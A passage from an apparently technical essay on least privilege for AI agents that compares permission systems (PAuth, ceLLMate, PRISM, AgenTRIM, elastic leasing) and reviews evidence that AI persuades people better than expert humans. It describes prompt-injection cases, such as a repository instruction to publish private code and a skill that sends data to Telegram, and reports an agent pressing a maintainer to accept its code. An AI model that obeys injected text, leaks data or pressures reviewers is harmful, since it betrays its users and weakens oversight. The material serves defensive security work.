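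Suppose a reviewer accepts one of the agent's changes. The build server compiles and tests the new code, which can use any package-publishing token the server has. The live service then runs the code with access to the customer database. Developers run it on their laptops, where it can read whatever they can. Other projects may also install and run the package. If the repository contains the file that lists who may merge changes, an accepted change could add the agent to that list, giving it a new permission as well as authority.

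These effects can occur even when the agent is honest and the reviewer is careful. A well-intentioned fix with a subtle bug could delete customers' records as completely as an attack could. On some projects, the build server tests each proposal before anyone reads it. If those tests can access a powerful token, the agent's code can use it before any review.

The access controls would be a poor guide to who could have caused such an incident. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal to give security officers a list of everyone with permission to access a compromised object, and note that the list would omit anyone who had access only through an intermediary. The list for the customer database would include the live service, but not the agent that wrote part of the service's code.

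### What people agree to do

The agent can affect more through its messages than through its code, because people can do things that no program in the company can. It might ask an administrator for a broader token, ask a developer to run a command, or ask a manager to send it a spreadsheet. It can also use messages to get its code accepted, by explaining why a suspicious line is necessary or why the change is urgent. How much authority this gives the agent depends on how often people agree.

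The best evidence that AI systems are good at getting agreement comes from politics and fundraising. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a neutral topic instead.

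Members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points, the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems raised it by about 13 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then raised agreement by 9.7 points, 4.1 fewer than the AI. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to about 51 words per message and made it wait about 92 seconds before replying. In the first experiment, without such limits, it had averaged 294 words and replied almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that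 its advantage comes from supplying more information, faster. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

An agent may not need to know much about a person to persuade them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study that found personalised messages significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had little effect and messages rich in facts worked best. A coding agent can easily write a long, factual account of why its change is correct.

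None of these participants was reviewing code. A code reviewer can read the change and run it, and may have to answer for the result. The experimenters also instructed the AI to persuade, which an agent's owner would not normally do. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). The AI did not persuade everyone. Of the participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

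The experiments show that text from an AI can change people's minds and lead them to act, but not how often a reviewer would accept a bad change. Reviewers can refuse, as the maintainer of an open-source project did when an agent pressed him to accept its code, according to an August 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute.

### How much a minimal permission set restricts

A sceptic could compare the agent that only proposes changes with one that can also merge them. The arrows from both agents lead to the same build server, customer database and laptops, so the topological bound on authority is the same for both, even though the first agent has exactly the permissions its job requires and the second has a dangerous one it doesn't need. If the reviewers accept everything, the agents' actual authority is the same too. The sceptic could conclude that the minimal set of permissions exists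 and the developer can find it, but that it restricts very little.

The objection holds for reviewers who accept everything, but it is too pessimistic about the rest. Suppose a reviewer misses 5% of harmful changes. An agent that can merge its own changes can merge every harmful one, while an agent that needs the reviewer's approval gets only one in 20 merged. If two such reviewers must both approve and their mistakes are independent, one in 400 gets merged. The company gets this benefit without having to predict what the agent will propose.

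Repeated attempts weaken the protection. With those two reviewers, an agent that makes 200 harmful proposals has about a 39% chance of getting at least one accepted, compared with 2.5% if it makes ten. The reviewers' mistakes also may not be independent, since the same persuasive explanation could mislead both. Having one reviewer judge the code without reading the agent's messages would probably help. The persuasion experiments suggest that limiting the length and speed of those messages could help too, though an AI under such limits still did as well as the coached debaters.

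Programs can be more dependable intermediaries than people. Miller and Shapiro describe a caretaker, a short program that Alice can use to give Bob temporary access to a resource. It forwards his requests to the resource until she switches it off. Bob never has permission to use the resource directly. After the switch-off, he still has permission to call the caretaker, but he no longer has authority to use the resource through it. Similar programs can forward only certain requests. For the coding agent, such a program might accept changes to the documentation and reject changes to the build instructions or the list of people who can merge. Someone can check a program like this by reading it, however complicated the agent is.

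*A Capability-Based Module System for Authority Control* (2017) defines authority so that it does not pass through intermediaries. A program that can use a resource only through a restrictive wrapper then has less authority than one with direct access. This makes it easier to check a design one part at a time. But by that definition, an agent whose proposals need approval would have no authority over a live service even if the reviewer approved everything. Somebody therefore still has to check that each intermediary does its job.

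Owners can also restrict how information flows. In another of Miller and Shapiro's examples, one program can only write a number to a shared variable and another can only read it, so the first can send the second numbers but not access rights, and the second can't send anything back. Parkinson and colleagues propose a looser rule for agents. Their system labels each right according to whether it exposes the agent to untrusted text, gives it sensitive data, or lets it send information out or change something. No session may combine all three labels. A label stays with the session even after the agent loses the right, because the agent may still have the text it read.

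A simulation of the GitHub attack illustrates the rule. In the attack, an instruction in a public repository tells an agent to publish its user's private code. The agent obtains read access to several private repositories, then asks for permission to propose a change to the public one. The system refuses, and it refuses again about half an hour later, when the agent no longer has access to the private code. The simulation uses parameters chosen for illustration, so it doesn't show how well the rule would work in practice.

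The rule holds however the agent behaves, provided that the labels are correct and every route goes through the system. It blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner makes an exception. It can't track information that the agent has passed to an unrelated person or program. It is better at preventing leaks than at blocking harmful code, because a harmful change to the live service needn't contain any private data.

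None of this is specific to AI. A junior developer who can only propose changes and write emails may also talk a reviewer into a mistake, and companies usually still restrict who can merge. But they can also take rights away from the programs that run the developer's code. If the build server tests proposals without the publishing token, no test can use the token, even if the reviewers accept everything. If the live service can read only the customer records it needs, any code the agent gets into it is limited to those records too. Each step removes an arrow from the graph and so reduces the agent's authority, although the agent's own permissions stay the same.

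## Defining least privilege per task

Even if no fixed set of privileges suits a general-purpose agent, each task it receives may need only a few. The most common solution is therefore to define least privilege separately for each task. When the user submits a task, a system works out which privileges the task needs, grants only those, and withdraws them when the task ends.

Let M(t) be a minimal set of privileges for task t, which the owner chooses if there are several, and let G(t) be the set the system grants. Any privilege in G(t) but not in M(t) is excess, and any in M(t) but not in G(t) is missing. The repair is to let G(t) vary with the task, with the aim of keeping both errors small.

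In the 1990s, Roshan Thomas and Ravi Sandhu proposed task-based authorization for people in organisations, in which a permission becomes active when a workflow reaches the step that needs it and lapses afterwards. For example, a manager might gain the right to approve a payment only after a clerk has prepared it. Somebody had designed the workflow in advance, so the software only had to track the current step. An AI agent's user supplies a sentence instead of a workflow, so the system has to infer the permissions from that sentence.

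### Over-privilege relative to a request

Wu and colleagues put their test for over-privileged skills, which asks whether the request authorises an action and whether the task needs it, in formal terms. Let p be the user's request, let σ be a skill, and let a be an action that the skill performs while handling p. The action is over-privileged if

type(a) ∈ T and (not Auth(a, p) or Unnec(a, p, σ)).

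T lists the sensitive types of action, which also include reading private data and making lasting changes. Auth(a, p) is true if the request covers the action's operation, the data it uses, the destination and the side effects. Unnec(a, p, σ) is true if the skill still completes the task without a. The task counts as complete only if the run without a keeps the core steps and side effects that the request calls for and its result satisfies the user's goal. The result doesn't have to match the original output.

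One skill in their study draws a graph of the user's periods of concentrated work, but also includes an instruction for the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram. A user who asks for the graph has not authorised the message and does not need it, so sending it fails both conditions.

An action can also pass one condition and fail the other. Suppose the skill could draw its graph only by uploading the records to an outside company. The upload would be necessary, but without the user's authorisation it would still be over-privileged. Requiring authorisation closes a gap in the definition for fixed programs, under which a programmer could make any access necessary by writing code that won't run without it.

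However, this definition covers only the actions a skill takes, not the rights it holds, which are what least privilege limits. A skill that held the right to delete every file but never used it would satisfy the definition, even though a prompt injection might later use that right. Judging a granted right requires checking whether the request authorises and requires any action that uses it.

Wu and colleagues tested their detector on 200 hand-labelled skills, half of them over-privileged. It scored 94.5% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. When they altered skills to restrain excessive actions, the number of those actions fell by 88.6%, and the skills still completed every task in the test. These are good results, but a skill comes with instructions and code that somebody can inspect beforehand, while an agent working without a skill has only the request.

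### From one sentence to three rules

To turn the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", from *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, into a policy, a system has to identify the website, the object and the action. The website is GitLab. The object is issue 745, although GitLab numbers issues separately in each project, so the system also has to know which project the user means, perhaps from the page that is open. The action is commenting. The narrow policy that Christodorescu and colleagues derive then consists of three rules:

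1. The agent can navigate to issue 745.
2. It can write in the comment box.
3. It can't use anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session.

Rules 1 and 2 make the policy sufficient, and rule 3 removes the excess.

Software can't enforce these rules until somebody connects them to what the agent does. A browser agent clicks and types, but a rule about clicks is of little use because the same point on the screen may hold a comment button on one page and a delete button on another. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the messages that the browser sends to the website. For example, a message to add a new login key to the user's GitLab account means the same thing whichever buttons the agent pressed. The website's developers publish a list of these messages with their meanings, and a browser extension blocks any message that the policy doesn't allow.

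Meng and colleagues gave their system a similar request, to post the comment "we are working on it" on a given GitLab issue. The system selected two policies, one for reading GitLab issues and one for writing them. These are apparently broader than rules 1 and 2, because the version-control policies in their benchmark had no parameters that could limit them to a single issue.

Next, the user types "summarize issue 745 for me". The agent still needs to read the issue but no longer needs to comment on it, so the system can withdraw its write permission. However, the agent's context (all the text the model is currently working from) now includes the issue, which a stranger may have written. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that the system could erase the context and predict a new policy from the new request. This is secure, but the agent loses whatever it had learned. If the system keeps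 the context, it has to change the policy while untrusted text may be steering the agent.

The danger is small in this example because the new privileges are a subset of the old ones. It would be greater if the user had asked for the summary before the comment, because the agent would then gain write access after reading text that might contain instructions about what to write. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as an open problem and recommend policy languages precise enough for someone to calculate how a new policy changes the agent's overall privileges. ceLLMate avoids the problem for now by handling only single-request tasks.

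### Who writes the policy

Other systems determine a task's permissions differently. *Progent* (2025) wraps an agent's tools and checks each call against rules that people write or a language model drafts. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, in which each online service independently works out which calls a task should produce. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) removes tools to find out what a type of task needs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Halil Burak Noyan trained a small language model to predict permissions from a task description.

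| System | Who or what writes the policy | Input | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | People, or a language model | General rules and the user's request | A wrapper checks each tool call |
| PAuth | A language model at each service | The task text, with the user's signature | The service checks each call and its values |
| ceLLMate | Website developers or other trusted parties write policies, and a model selects among them | The request and the descriptions of the policies | A browser extension checks each message to a website |
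| PRISM | An algorithm | Trial runs with some tools removed, then the task text | The agent can call only the tools it has been given |
| Noyan's classifier | A small language model, within limits set by the company | The task description | The system issues only the predicted credentials |

PAuth gives the most precise answer to what "least" could mean for a task. Sharma and colleagues begin with OAuth, the standard many websites use to let other programs act in a user's account. Under OAuth, a user who wants an agent to pay Bob $100 must grant it the right to make transfers. A $500 spending limit would help, but the agent could still pay $499. PAuth aims to authorise only the $100 payment to Bob.

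It can do this even if nobody knows the amount when the task begins. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. A language model at Chase translates the request into a short program, and ordinary software extracts the one transfer Chase should expect. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure so the agent can't alter it. Chase then accepts a transfer of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to send $301, or to pay somebody else, Chase asks the user. A policy can therefore contain a formula in place of a value, which partly answers the complaint that an agent's needs become known too late.

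Luo and colleagues approach necessity through experiments. For a tool j, a task t and a set S of other tools, they define

N(j | t, S) = Pr(success with S and j) − Pr(success with S but not j).

This handles the program that could deliver its report by email or through a shared folder. If S includes the folder, email adds nothing, so N is 0. If S is empty, the program is certain to fail without email and succeeds with it, so N is 1.

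Luo and colleagues can't test every combination of tools, because an agent with 47 tools has about 140 trillion possible sets. So they ran 512 trials on each of three benchmarks and trained a model to estimate the rest. The model correctly predicted the effect of removing one or two tools in 88.7% of cases, and was right in 81.4% of cases when only 20% to 40% of the tools remained, which is closer to a minimal set. The model also relies on the assumption that extra tools never reduce success, which they admit is sometimes false.

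In one case, an assistant with those 47 tools had to find a failed release in the logs and file a bug report. Its success rate fell from 93% to 5% when it couldn't read cloud files, and to 8% when it couldn't create an issue. When it had every tool, it used a command-line tool in 31% of runs, but without that tool it read copies of the logs elsewhere and still succeeded. A policy based on recorded use would have kept this powerful tool even though the task didn't require it.

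Luo and colleagues group tasks with similar needs, because a separate set for every task would be hard to reuse or review. PRISM therefore grants one set to each group, which may include more than a particular task requires. They also found that sets that support the tasks equally well can differ in how dangerous they are. When they stopped choosing sets by how far an attacker could get, task success barely changed, but the share of high-risk tools within an attacker's reach rose from 15.9% to 27.3%.

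Enforcing a task's permissions is easier than deriving them from the user's request. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers wrote out the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the service compared every call with that list. A version that ties each credential to a secret key passed all eight checks, including some with stolen credentials and altered requests. The researchers didn't try to infer the list from the user's request, but this definition of least privilege depends on that step.

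### What the tests measured

The systems' results look impressive side by side, but most of them measure different things.

| System | Test set | Legitimate work | Attacks | Needed privileges refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAuth | 100 tasks and 634 calls outside them | 100 clarified tasks ran without a question to the user, as did 71 in their original wording | Stopped all 634 calls | None in clarified tasks; 29 original tasks led to a question |
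| ceLLMate | 209 tasks for selecting policies; 2 GitLab tasks and 12 scripted attacks | Correct policies for 96% to 99% of the 209 tasks, depending on the model | Stopped all 12 | Some of the remaining 1% to 4%, which also include excessive grants |
| PRISM | 325 tasks and 486 injection cases | 78.2% success, against 79.4% with every tool | A high-risk action occurred in 6.1% of cases, against 58.2% with every tool | No separate figure |
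| Progent, as Luo and colleagues ran it | The same as for PRISM | 76.3% success | A high-risk action occurred in 20.5% of cases | No separate figure |
| Noyan's classifier | 600 task descriptions, 100 of them for testing | No agent carried out the tasks | None tested | At least one in 21% of tasks, or 23% with the company's limits added |

"Stopped" means something different for PAuth and ceLLMate. When PAuth stops a call, it asks the user to decide, so each of its 634 successes depends on the user's answer. Users who approve nearly every prompt might let some of those calls through. ceLLMate blocks the message without asking. Its 12 attacks were scripts that simulated an agent already under an attacker's control, and each tried something the policy ruled out, such as deleting a project. They show that the enforcement works, but Meng and colleagues point out that it can't prevent misuse of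 actions the policy allows, such as posting a harmful comment on an issue.

The percentages for PRISM and PAuth aren't comparable, even though both tests draw on the AgentDojo benchmark. PRISM's injection cases tested live models, which don't always follow an attacker's text. Even with every tool available, 41.8% of these cases led to no high-risk action. The 6.1% therefore reflects the model's resistance as well as the policy, whereas all 634 of PAuth's calls reached the check.

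Only PRISM and Progent were tested on the same tasks and attacks. But Luo and colleagues wrote the Progent rules, using a template for each class of task, so the comparison may not show how well Progent would do with better rules. The models were also fairly old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. PRISM's small drop in task success is still useful evidence because it comes from agents that attempted the tasks. Most of the tools in these benchmarks seem unnecessary for most of the tasks.

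### Errors in both directions

A predicted policy can grant unnecessary permissions or withhold necessary ones. Noyan measured both errors with 600 invented tasks for a fictional company with six departments. Each task's label listed the minimum permissions it required, out of 15 options such as reading a database or sending external email. At one setting, the small model granted an unnecessary permission in 23% of the 100 test tasks and withheld a necessary one in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, granted an unnecessary permission in 42% and withheld a necessary one in 11%.

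A stricter threshold for granting permissions mainly replaces unnecessary grants with missing ones. At its strictest setting, the small model granted fewer unnecessary permissions but withheld at least one needed permission in 27% of tasks. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that for practical use, fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and the share of correct grants, averaged over the permissions, had to be at least 90%. No setting met both conditions. Replacing the prediction for external email with a fixed list of allowed cases raised the share of correct grants to 94%, but 18% of tasks would still have lacked a needed permission.

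Noyan reports that the whole system removes 84.4% of the attack surface, compared with 27.9% for limits based on the department alone. This figure weights each permission by its risk and uses a grant of all 15 permissions as the baseline. But it also counts the removal of permissions that a task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The remaining excess is a better sign of the classifier's quality. At the recommended setting, the average task kept permissions with a total weight of about 4.9 out of 31. Only about 0.5 of that was unnecessary, so the system's main weakness is that it refuses permissions that tasks need.

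Models also made both kinds of error when selecting policies for ceLLMate. In one case, a model confused a wish list with a shopping cart. In another, a model should have let the agent create and rename a board but left out the renaming. Some policies also required values, such as a maximum price, and the models got both the policies and the values right in 26 to 31 of 32 shopping tasks.

A policy can also match the request and still allow too much. If the user authorises a purchase under $50, the agent might check out two carts at $49 each. Meng and colleagues address this with an optional counter that limits how often the agent can perform an action.

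Sharma and colleagues argue that PAuth's errors are mostly harmless, because a mistranslated request nearly always leads to an extra question. A bad call would get through only if the mistaken policy happened to match its recipient and amount. This argument is persuasive for random mistakes, but less so for plausible misreadings. In one of their examples, the user asks for a refund of "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The policy allows a payment to the sender of the first incoming transaction of exactly 10.00. If two people had each sent 10.00, PAuth could authorise a refund to the wrong one without asking the user.

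### The tasks behind the feasibility claim

Noyan's claim that least privilege is feasible for individual tasks relies on each task arriving as machine-readable text. But that text may not specify which privileges the task needs, although it mostly did in each of these studies.

Independent experts who labelled Noyan's tasks agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, scoring 0.967 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. This is good evidence that many office tasks need a definite set of permissions, at least when the choice is among 15 broad ones. It also shows that few tasks in the set had needs that were open to dispute. The two researchers who labelled the ceLLMate tasks resolved their disagreements by refining the tasks and the policies. ceLLMate also refuses requests that don't name a website, so it would accept "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" but grant nothing for "purchase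 a coffee maker".

Sharma and colleagues also tested the original wordings. One original task was to add a new colleague to the "necessary channels" in the chat service Slack, and the clarified version named the channels "general" and "random". With PAuth, 29 of the 100 original tasks needed a decision from the user, while none of the clarified tasks did.

The PAuth paper treats ambiguity as a separate problem from authorization. Even for the clear task of paying Bob exactly $100, OAuth grants the right to make any transfer, so clarifying a request wouldn't remove the over-privilege. That is a sound argument against OAuth, but it doesn't establish that an ordinary request has a definite set of needs, because the paper assumes clear tasks from the start. In practice, the paper suggests, the agent could restate the task and have the user confirm it, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary.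 PAuth's security then relies on the user reviewing each restatement carefully.

ceLLMate also needs the available policies to have a suitable order. Meng and colleagues say that if several policies cover the same action, the system must be able to tell which allows the least, and that otherwise "least privilege" is undefined. Their stated condition is a partial order by inclusion, but any collection of sets has one. What they need is presumably that competing policies lie one inside another, which the people who write the policies have to arrange. For their evaluation, the researchers wrote policies that met the requirement.

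Noyan attributes the remaining errors to coarse permissions, since the right to read a database covers both harmless and confidential data. This explains many of the unnecessary grants, a quarter of which were for that permission. It explains the refusals less well, because they were spread almost evenly over 12 of the 15 permissions. Splitting the permissions more finely might even add refusals, since the model would have more permissions to predict.

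Every task in Noyan's test was also legitimate. An attacker may be able to influence the description the classifier reads, and Noyan expects the classifier to grant too many permissions if that description has been poisoned. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion, namely that for clear, self-contained tasks, software can remove most unnecessary permissions with little overhead but still refuses needed ones too often to run without help.

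### Where a task begins and ends

Even perfect prediction would require a definition of what counts as one task. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's proposal on the blog of the internet company Cloudflare, treats each run as a separate task, so an agent that runs on a schedule starts a new task each time. A single instruction from a person may start several. The permissions come from a template written in advance. A bookkeeping template might let the agent read three tables and post to one channel. The agent can't extend its permissions during the run, so any work that needs more requires a new task.

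An agent's privileges depend on where one task ends and the next begins. Suppose a developer wants an agent to find a bug in private code and then answer a question on a public page. If this is one task, the agent can read the code and post publicly at the same time. If it is two tasks, the agent never holds both rights at once, although it could still carry private text into the second task unless the system clears its context. When a task combines two smaller ones with fixed needs, its minimal set of privileges is the union of theirs, so treating everything the agent will ever do as one task produces the broad fixed grant that the per-task definition was meant to replace.

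Designers have reasons to prefer different task boundaries. Sharma and colleagues expect agents to put more calls into each task, because the user then has less to confirm. Longer tasks add little excess privilege in PAuth, which authorises particular calls with particular values, but they give the user a longer text to check. In a system that grants whole tools, such as PRISM, a longer task tends to give the agent access to more tools.

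Templates still need somebody to decide what "least" means. Silverlock accepts this and would use records of past runs to suggest changes for a policy owner to review, much like the audit that Parkinson and colleagues propose. This approach works for bookkeeping that repeats every night, but a personal agent may never receive the same request twice.

### "Run my inbox"

Suppose a user asks an agent to "run my inbox". The privileges the agent needs depend on mail that hasn't arrived. It may have to pay an invoice, change the calendar after an invitation, or find a document in almost any folder to answer a colleague's question. Privileges sufficient for everything that might arrive would be close to the user's full set. A per-task grant can therefore be almost as broad as a fixed one, because a single task can also be open-ended.

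When permissions are coarse, a short list of them can still grant much more access than a task needs. For example, a classifier like Noyan's might predict only permissions to read and send email, but an agent that can read all of a person's mail and write to anybody can leak the entire mailbox.

The more cautious systems would give the work back to the user. ceLLMate grants no permissions when the prompt is to follow the commands on a website, which is Meng and colleagues' example of an underspecified prompt. It would probably treat the inbox the same way. PAuth marks any value that depends on a model's reading of a document as unpredictable and asks the user about the call that contains it. For the inbox, it could ask about nearly every reply. Progent could instead update its rules as messages arrive. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns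 that such updates may loosen the restrictions if a tool's output contains an attacker's instructions, and an inbox contains a lot of text from strangers.

The user could divide the work into narrower tasks, such as accepting meeting invitations from colleagues when the calendar is free, or filing newsletters. Each task has fairly definite needs, and together they might cover much of an ordinary inbox. Each remaining message still has to be matched to a task. If the message's content determines the task, the sender can influence what the agent is allowed to do. If the user decides in advance, they need a rule for every kind of message that could justify a payment or the release of a document.

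## Defining least privilege per step

Under the per-step definition of least privilege, an agent should hold, at each moment, only the privileges that its next action requires. An agent that manages someone's inbox may eventually have to pay an invoice, but it doesn't need access to the bank account while it files a newsletter.

Suppose an agent carries out actions a₁ to aₙ, and let need(aₖ) be the set of privileges that action aₖ uses. A grant that lasts for the whole task must contain all of these sets. Under the per-step definition, the agent holds only need(aₖ) during action aₖ. In the inbox example, each set may be tiny even though together they may cover almost everything the user can do.

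The definition also helps with tasks that have several minimal sets. A developer who wants the team to know that a build is fixed may not care whether the agent uses an issue comment, the chat or email. Once the agent decides to post a particular message in the chat, that action normally has a least set, because it requires one specific right. But this precision comes from the agent's decision, which may be a bad one.

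Some ordinary programs divide their privileges by stage. In the SSH daemon that Provos and colleagues redesigned, the privileged process accepts different requests once the user has logged in. They could write these stages into the program because they knew them in advance, whereas an agent often chooses its next action only after seeing the result of the last one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends issuing authority just in time. When the agent proposes a call, the system checks the operation, its arguments and its timing against what the user delegated, and only then issues a credential. The agent needs some credential to make the request, so the paper separates an identity, which only proves which program is asking, from the authority to act.

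The per-step definition of least privilege requires changing the set of permitted calls as the work proceeds, as well as checking each call. *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), says developers should have every tool call authorized against a policy before it runs. But if the policy allows everything the user can do, every call passes and the agent still has standing access to all of it.

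### Choosing which tools to expose

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sits between an agent and its tools. Before deployment, the system lists the tools it finds in the agent's code and in test runs, and labels each one by risk. Tools that only read are low-risk by default, and tools that change something are high-risk.

At each step, the agent proposes one or more calls, and the system applies a simple rule:

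- If all the proposed tools are low-risk, the agent can use any low-risk tool.
- If they are all high-risk, it can use only the tools it proposed.
- If the proposal mixes the two, it can use only low-risk tools, and it has to propose the others again later.

A second language model then reviews each high-risk call. It receives only a short summary of the task's progress, not the agent's reasoning. If it rejects the call, the system records the rejection in the agent's context so the agent doesn't keep retrying the call.

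Betser and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, whose simulated tasks cover banking, travel, office work and chat. With GPT-4o and the most effective attack they tried, prompt injections succeeded in 24.3% of cases without the system and 2.3% with it. When there was no attack, the system raised the share of tasks completed from 71.1% to 77.1%. This is probably because its progress summaries help the agent stop repeating the same call. Completion dropped significantly without them. The system took about 1.8 times as long as the plain agent and cost about twice as much.

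Most of the remaining attacks used a low-risk tool. In the chat tasks, an injected message told the agent to visit a website, which counts as reading, and this attack succeeded about half the time. The system doesn't apply least privilege to reading, because the agent keeps any low-risk tool it proposes. When the researchers labelled every tool high-risk instead, the agent completed substantially fewer tasks. So the good results depend partly on leaving a large category of privileges unrestricted.

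Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, choose the tools without asking the agent what it wants to do. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, requires a description of each tool that lists the facts that must hold before its use, the facts it makes true, its risk, and any facts that count as authorization. A search program uses these descriptions to find a path of tools from the present state to the user's goal. It picks the path with the lowest score:

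score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The operator chooses λ, the weight on total risk. If a safe path takes six steps and a dangerous shortcut takes one, their scores are 6 and 1 + 4λ, so the program selects the safe path when λ is above 1.25.

The agent sees only the tools that come next on the chosen path, and a risky tool stays hidden until the state contains its authorization. If a user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget, the path is to search for the email, read it, write a draft and send it. The send tool becomes visible only after an earlier step has confirmed the recipient. If the user wants only a summary, the send tool never appears, because no path to a summary needs it. If no trusted source can supply a missing authorization, the system exposes no risky tool and requests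 outside help.

Iyer and Babu tested this with 100 simulated tools and an agent that obeys every injected instruction if it can see the necessary tool. Injections always succeeded when the agent could see all the tools. They succeeded 25% of the time when it could see only the next tools on the shortest path, and never when the gate was added. The agent still completed all 182 ordinary tasks. Seven commercial and open models had the same injection success rates, 25% without the gate and 0% with it.

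These results confirm that an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have, but they are weak evidence of how often the method would help in practice. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks and the attacks, and the 25% is the share of stress tasks that contained a dangerous shortcut. Their software also forced models to pick a tool wherever the provider supported doing so, which left the models little room to refuse. When Iyer and Babu let injected text forge the authorization, the success rate with the gate returned to 25%.

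The gate's strictness also depends on what establishes each fact. In the benchmark, reading an email counts as approval to delete it, which few users would accept. Facts never leave the state, so a confirmed recipient stays confirmed. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after authorization or check the arguments of an authorized call. The agent could therefore confirm Dana as the recipient and then send the message to somebody else.

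### Elastic least privilege

Elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues propose for agents such as the GitHub coding assistant, doesn't require anyone to work out exactly what each step needs. The agent can ask for extra rights and pays for them by the minute from a budget. A credential issuer, which is ordinary software outside the model, keeps the accounts and withdraws the rights. It works within three limits:

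- The baseline is the small set of rights the agent always holds, at no cost.
- The envelope, which the owner sets, is the most the agent can acquire without a change of policy.
- The ceiling, which the organisation's security staff set, forbids some operations and combinations outright, however much budget the agent has. One is the combination of the labels for untrusted text, sensitive data and outward or state-changing actions, which comes from Meta's Agents Rule of Two.

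The agent leases every right above the baseline. A lease can last at most L/w, where w is the weight of the right, 1 for a read and 3 for a write. With L set to 60 minutes, the agent can hold read access for up to an hour and write access for up to 20 minutes. The right ends when the lease expires, when the agent gives it back, or when the budget runs out.

At any moment, the agent pays for its extra rights at the rate

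ρ = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …).

The factor s, which Parkinson and colleagues call stiffness, measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination. It is defined as s = 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the largest fraction of any forbidden combination that the session already has. With one of the three labels in the Rule of Two, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. With all three it would be infinite, but the issuer refuses such a request before calculating any cost. Because s multiplies the whole sum, a right that brings the session closer to a forbidden combination also raises the cost of every extra right the agent already holds.

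The factors h₁, h₂ and so on discourage repeated requests. In the paper's example, a new right has h = 1 + 0.25 × Σ 2^(−m/30), where the sum covers all earlier requests, including refused ones, and m is the number of minutes since each. A request made a moment ago adds almost 0.25 to h, and one made 30 minutes ago adds 0.125.

The budget refills at a steady rate r up to a fixed capacity. The issuer grants a request only if the current budget could cover the new total rate for a set time (10 minutes in the example). If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline.

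This puts a limit on how much extra privilege the agent can hold over time. Let e(t) be the total weight of its extra rights at time t. Over any period of length T,

∫ e(t) dt ≤ b + rT + D,

where b is the budget at the start and D is any credit the owner adds during the period. The proof is short. The agent can't spend more than it had at the start plus what it receives, because the budget never falls below zero. It pays at least e(t) per minute, because s and every h are at least 1. With the example's capacity of 600 units and refill of 5 units a minute, an agent that gets no extra credit can use at most 900 units of weight in an hour. That equals holding five write rights for the whole hour.

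The limit doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, but it holds only if every route to a resource goes through the issuer. Withdrawing a credential also takes time, and during the delay the agent can have more access than the limit allows. GitHub can already issue tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories. To end one after a few minutes, the service would have to check during use that the token is still valid, or a program between the agent and the service would have to stop forwarding requests.

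Because the limit caps exposure, not harm, Parkinson and colleagues recommend that rights whose misuse would be irreversible either fall under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

The idea of charging for risky access predates AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues trace it from a 2004 proposal for US intelligence staff, through markets in risk tokens, to role-based access control with budgets. They add a tool interface that would show the agent how much each candidate action would raise the rate and how much its unused rights are costing, so it can compare costs before it acts.

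### Repairing the build for 93 units

In the paper's example, the coding assistant can always read the issues of a public repository. Strangers can write those issues, so the session starts with the label for untrusted text and s is 1.5. At minute 40, the developer asks the assistant to repair a failing build.

The assistant first requests only the right to read the code, at a rate of 1.5 units a minute. After six minutes it finds the fault and requests the right to write. Writing to a public repository adds a second label, so s rises to 3. The earlier request makes h about 1.22 for the new right, and the total rate is 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. The assistant finishes six minutes later and gives both rights back.

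| Plan | Rights held above the baseline | Minutes | Units per minute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask when needed | Read code | 6 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Ask when needed | Read and write code | 6 | 14 | 84 |
| Ask for everything at the start | Read and write code | 20 | 12 | 240 |

If the assistant requests each right only when it needs it, the total is 93 units, and it holds write access for 6 minutes. If it requests both rights at the start and keeps them for the full 20-minute lease, the total is 240 units.

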